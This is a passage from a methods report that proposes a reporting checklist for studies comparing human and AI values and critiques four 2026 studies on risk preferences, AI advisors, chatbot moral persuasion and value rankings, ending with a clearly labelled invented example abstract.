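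Companies may also have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how they trained an unreleased model. Those reasons rarely apply to the number of participants, what the company asked them or how much it paid them. OpenAI described how it screened the contractors for InstructGPT, and this doesn't seem to have helped its competitors much. If a company has to withhold something that affects the result, such as a system prompt, it can say so and make a narrower claim.

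McKee notes that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that the legal language may discourage them from reporting harm even when the agreement allows it. Papers should therefore state whether participants signed such an agreement and whether it allowed them to report harm.

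## Judging published studies: a minimum set of items

The list below draws on the earlier sections and is short so that editors, reviewers and other labs can use it to check a paper. It is this report's own synthesis, and no journal, conference or standards body has adopted it.

| | Item | Required | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the score stands for: a preference, a goal or a value | Always | Abstract |
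| 2 | Exact question, instructions and answer options | Always | Appendix, with the main question in the text |
| 3 | Reliability of the answers in this sample | Always | Main text |
| 4 | Sampling frame, country, language and dates | Always | Main text |
| 5 | People and judgments at each step, and the result before exclusions | Always | Main text |
| 6 | Ethics review, consent, pay and time taken | Always | Main text |
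| 7 | Model versions, access route and settings | Always | Appendix |
| 8 | Prompts, and how the lab generated and selected replies | Always | Appendix |
| 9 | Assignment, order and blinding | Always | Main text |
| 10 | Preregistration and deviations, or a statement that there was no plan | Always | Main text |
| 11 | Reasons for the number of people and of prompts | Always | Main text |
| 12 | Main result in its original units, with an interval and what it allows for | Always | Abstract |
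| 13 | One row of data per judgment, stored replies and code | Always | Data repository |
| 14 | Evidence that the score reflects values | For claims about values, not just choices | Main text |
| 15 | Evidence that the measure works alike in each group | For claims comparing groups, or people with models | Appendix |
| 16 | A direct test of the difference | For claims that one effect is larger than another | Main text |
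| 17 | A comparison that rules out regression to the mean | For claims that people changed | Main text |
| 18 | The range of differences too small to matter | For claims of no difference | Main text |
| 19 | Agreement between the AI judge and people | For results that a model scored | Appendix |

Authors can satisfy any item by stating that they didn't take the step it covers, although they may then have to make a narrower claim. A gap in reporting threatens a claim if the missing information could overturn it. Other gaps only make a result harder to repeat or compare with other work.

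### Routine items in three of four studies

Four studies from 2026 show how the list works. In three of them, participants read AI output or talked with AI systems. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared people's attitudes to risk with those of language models. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which AI advisors people would consult. Teng and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people about moral judgments. In the fourth study, participants only ranked statements.

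| Item | Fish and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Prolific, US and UK, first language English | Prolific, US and UK, first language English | Adverts and emails at the University of Hong Kong |
| Dates | 21 and 24 September 2026 | Not found in the paper | Not found in the paper |
| Preregistration | Two plans on AsPredicted | Not found in the paper | Not found in the paper |
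| Reason for the number of people | Not found in the paper | A pilot with 72 people | A calculation that assumed a large effect |
| People analysed | 547 of 840 | 121; attention-check failures not found in the paper | 53 of 54, and 47 two weeks later |
| Ethics review | Not found in the paper | University board | University board, with a reference number |
| Pay | About $18 an hour, plus bonuses | $12.55 an hour, for a median of 21 minutes | Not found in the paper |
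| Participants' data | Not found in the paper | Not found in the paper | On request |

Most of these gaps only limit comparison. The ones that threaten a claim are specific to each study.

### Risk surveys and risky advice

Fish and colleagues at the company Prior Computers asked whether standard measures of risk-taking predict how a model handles realistic dilemmas. They gave 54 models surveys about risk, choices between lotteries and safe payments, and dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The human participants took one of the surveys, which has 30 questions, and made lottery choices that could earn them real money. In the first experiment, 254 people also described two dilemmas of their own and compared a reply from Grok 4.20, which tends to be bold, with one from the more cautious GPT 5.6 Terra. In the second, 293 people wrote replies to other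 people's dilemmas.

For people, each extra point on the seven-point survey predicted a 0.17-point stronger preference for Grok's reply, on a scale from −2 to 2. The interval runs from almost zero to 0.33, and the survey explained 1.7% of the variation. For the 29 models that passed tests of competence and consistency, the slope was 0.53 and the survey explained 28%. Lottery choices didn't clearly predict either group's preferences.

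Other labs could copy much of this reporting. Fish and colleagues preregistered their exclusion rules and their main analyses of the human data. They list every model's identifier and settings, and link to a page-by-page walkthrough of what participants saw. They also compared their AI judge's ratings of how risky each reply was with participants' own labels, and they report the agreement expected by chance. The judge matched 66% of the labels exactly, against 39% by chance. When ties counted as matches, it agreed with 92%, only four points above the 88% expected by chance.

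The first problem is the claim that models behave like people. On the writing task, the survey predicted how risky the models' advice was but not how risky people's was. Fish and colleagues report this in the results section, but in the abstract they describe the models' pattern on this task as matching the human one. They also conclude that the survey has "amplified" predictive power in models, but they report no direct test of that difference. Based on the published figures, the slopes for models and people differ by 0.36, with an interval from about zero to 0.72, so the evidence is borderline.

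The regression also treats the 29 models as independent, although they come from only six companies and models from one company tend to answer alike. Readers can check the effect of this because the paper reports every model's scores. When models are compared only within companies, the slope for preferred replies falls from 0.53 to about 0.09, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.6. For written advice, the slope rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, but its interval includes zero. Much of the link with preferred replies may therefore come from differences between companies. The researchers tested their predictions on five newer models, but these came from three of the same companies, so the test can't settle whether it does.

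The researchers also excluded 40% of participants from the first experiment and 30% from the second, and the paper doesn't report an analysis that keeps as many of them as possible. The interval for humans barely excludes zero, so the interval from such an analysis might or might not exclude it. These gaps cast doubt on the claims that models resemble people and that surveys work better on models. They matter less for the finding that, among current models, riskier survey answers go with riskier advice.

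### Advisors that share a user's reasons

Park and colleagues separated what an AI advisor recommends from the reasons it gives. Their 121 participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. The researchers used each person's scores to decide which option that person's values favoured. They then showed replies from three advisors:

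| Advisor | Recommended option | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | The one the person's values favoured | Fitted the person's values | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | The one the person's values favoured | Appealed to the competing value | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | The other one | Fitted the person's values | 40% |

The shares show which advisor participants said they would want to ask about a similar decision. The reason-aligned advisor led the decision-aligned one by 10 percentage points (interval 4 to 16) and the fully aligned one by 8 points (3 to 14). Participants then considered new tasks, such as apologising to a friend or screening job candidates. They declined to consult any advisor in 12% of cases and declined to let any advisor act for them in 38%, a difference of 26 points (20 to 32).

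Park and colleagues' materials are exemplary. They print all eight dilemmas, all 32 replies and the exact questions, so another lab could reuse them. They had 42 annotators check whether readers could tell what each reply recommended and which value it appealed to. They give intervals for the main comparisons and label the exploratory analyses. They report enough detail for readers to spot one slip. Annotators are said to have identified the value in 94% of replies overall, but in only 92% of one type and 88% of the other, and the overall rate can't be higher than both.

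Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice favour an advisor that reasons from their values but recommends the opposite decision, but their results have a simpler explanation. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and agreed with the option their values favoured in 60% of cases. Two advisors recommended that option, so each would get about 30%, and the only advisor recommending the alternative would get 40%. The observed shares were almost exactly these. This would also explain why the fully aligned and decision-aligned advisors, which differed only in their reasons, did about equally well.

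The lab could have tested this by asking participants what they would do themselves, but the paper reports no such question. It could also have shown them the fourth possible reply, which the researchers had already written and which recommends the alternative for reasons that don't fit the person's values. The annotators did say what they would do and fill in the values questionnaire, but the paper doesn't report whether their values predicted their decisions. This is a gap in item 14, and it threatens the main claim.

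The intervals account for differences between people but not between the eight dilemmas. If the reason-aligned advisor's lead over the decision-aligned one varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for that lead would widen to about 1 to 19 points. The evidence that people are reluctant to let an advisor act is much stronger, because the effect is large and the same six tasks appeared in both roles. However, every task was hypothetical.

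### A chatbot that argues about morals

In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, 53 participants rated eight immoral acts before and after five-minute chatbot conversations. For half of the acts, a chatbot argued for a change in the rating. For the other half, which served as controls, a neutral chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Ratings fell by about half a point when the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency and rose by 1.25 points when it argued for strictness.

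Teng and colleagues publish the full instructions for both chatbots and the wording of all eight acts. They give means and standard deviations at each stage and compare the six people who dropped out with those who stayed. They used an experimenter who couldn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, so that participants could speak freely.

According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over two weeks, with Cohen's d rising from 0.735–1.576 to 1.038–2.069. The main text gives the last figure as 2.269. These numbers appear to be the standard deviations of the changes in ratings, mislabelled as effect sizes, because treating them that way reproduces the paper's p-values. Dividing the average changes by them gives the real effect sizes. Among the 26 people who experienced both directions and returned two weeks later, d fell from 0.79 to 0.65 for strictness and from 0.54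 to 0.51 for leniency. The researchers also found no difference when they tested the ratings straight after the conversation against those two weeks later, so the claim that the effect grew is unsupported.

Whether the effect lasted is harder to judge. The researchers split the control acts by whether the first rating was above or below five, to rule out regression to the mean. Straight after the conversations, ratings had moved only where the chatbot had argued for a change, which is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. But people can remember a rating for five minutes, so regression to the mean should appear mainly later. By the follow-up, the control ratings that had started above five had fallen too, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. They do not report a test comparing the change from first rating to follow-up with the change in these controls.

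Their overall persuasion index still has this problem because it scores the persuasive chatbot and the control acts differently. For the chatbot, it counts any move in the direction the chatbot argued for, which was towards the middle unless the first rating was exactly five. For the control acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression from the two ends of the scale partly cancels out.

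Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The paper doesn't report asking participants whether they had noticed it, or debriefing them. The missing evidence casts doubt on the claims about lasting change and awareness, but the immediate shift still looks real.

### Ranking 140 moral statements

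*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the value priorities of 35 people with those of 12 language models. Participants sorted 140 moral statements into nine levels of priority, each with a fixed number of places, so they could not rate every statement as important. Each model ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 240 rankings in total.

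The researchers found three shared viewpoints among the people and called the most common one "Empathic Protection". They then drew a map of the statements for the people and another for each model, and measured how well the maps matched after rotation. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature had no score because the model's ten rankings were too alike to produce a map.

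Zheng and colleagues print the statements with the value each is meant to express, and they report how consistent each model was. They also publish the awkward result that when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. They describe the human result as a reference for this sample, not as universal morality, and disclose that their own laboratory approved the study's ethics.

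Some gaps mainly limit comparison with other work. Three of Schwartz's 19 values have no statements, while 42 of the 140 statements are about concern for the welfare of all people. The main table of alignment scores has no intervals.

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of map don't measure the same thing. The human map places each statement by how highly the three viewpoints rank it. A model's map comes from how its ten rankings vary, and repeated runs of one model differ largely by chance. If the maps reflected that chance variation, less consistent models might get higher scores simply because they vary more. Less consistent models do tend to score higher in the published tables. Among scored models, the rank correlation between consistency and alignment is −0.75 at the lower temperature and −0.67 at the higher one. This casts doubt on the claim that the scores show how closely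 a model's priorities resemble people's.

The paper also compares each model's average ranking more directly with the human viewpoint closest to it. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. The most useful addition would be the typical correlation between two participants' rankings, which the researchers had to calculate to find the viewpoints. If two people agree no more closely than a person and a model do, we can learn little about AI from the low correlations.

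### Which studies could be compared

The studies by Fish and colleagues and by Park and colleagues are the best pair to compare. Both recruited English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific and asked about their preferences for AI advice on everyday dilemmas. But one asked which reply people preferred, and the other asked which advisor they would want to consult. If the studies had used the same question and some of the same dilemmas, another lab could compare how well each questionnaire predicts those preferences.

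Readers can compare the studies by Fish and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues only through the models common to both. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have usable risk scores in the first study and also ranked the statements in the second. A reader could check whether models that rank security highly also give cautious advice, but with only five models the answer would be rough.

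Park et al. and Zheng et al. both use Schwartz's theory, so readers could compare their participants on broad groups of values, such as concern for others versus personal success. The comparison would be weak because the 140 statements cover those groups unevenly and the 35 people lived in 22 countries. Teng et al.'s experiment is hard to compare with any of the others because it is the only one that measures change.

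The single addition that would help most is the 21-item values questionnaire that Park and colleagues used. It is short, and the other three studies could each have learned something from it:

- Fish and colleagues could have tested whether people's values predict the advice they prefer better than their attitude to risk does.
- Zheng and colleagues could have checked whether people's rankings of the statements match their answers to an established measure.
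- Teng and colleagues could have given it before the conversations and again two weeks later, to find out whether people's values had changed or only their ratings of particular acts. They would have needed a Chinese version, and evidence that it works like the English one before comparing scores across studies.

### The invented study in under 200 words

This is how the invented lab could report its study, with the full wording and settings in an appendix. Every detail is invented.

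> We tested whether people prefer replies from model B, which we tuned on the stated values of 600 other adults, to replies from the untuned model A (chat-3-2026-02-11). We preregistered the plan on 9 March 2026. From 10 to 12 March, we enrolled 300 US members of one online platform. For each of ten everyday dilemmas, they saw one unedited reply from each model, in random order and without model names, and answered "Which reply do you prefer?" We excluded 60 people under preregistered rules. The other 240 chose B in 1,320 of 2,400 comparisons (55%; 95% interval 48% to 62%, allowing for variation among people and prompts). With everyone included, B's share was 52%. When participants repeated a comparison, they made the same choice 70% of the time. The models may be equally popular. We had a 29% chance of detecting a true share of 55%. B's replies were a fifth longer than A's. We have no evidence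 that these choices reflect values. An ethics board approved the study, participants consented, and we paid them $3 for a median of 12 minutes. Our archive contains the wording, settings, prompts, replies, code and one row per judgment. The provider will retire the model on 15 January 2027.
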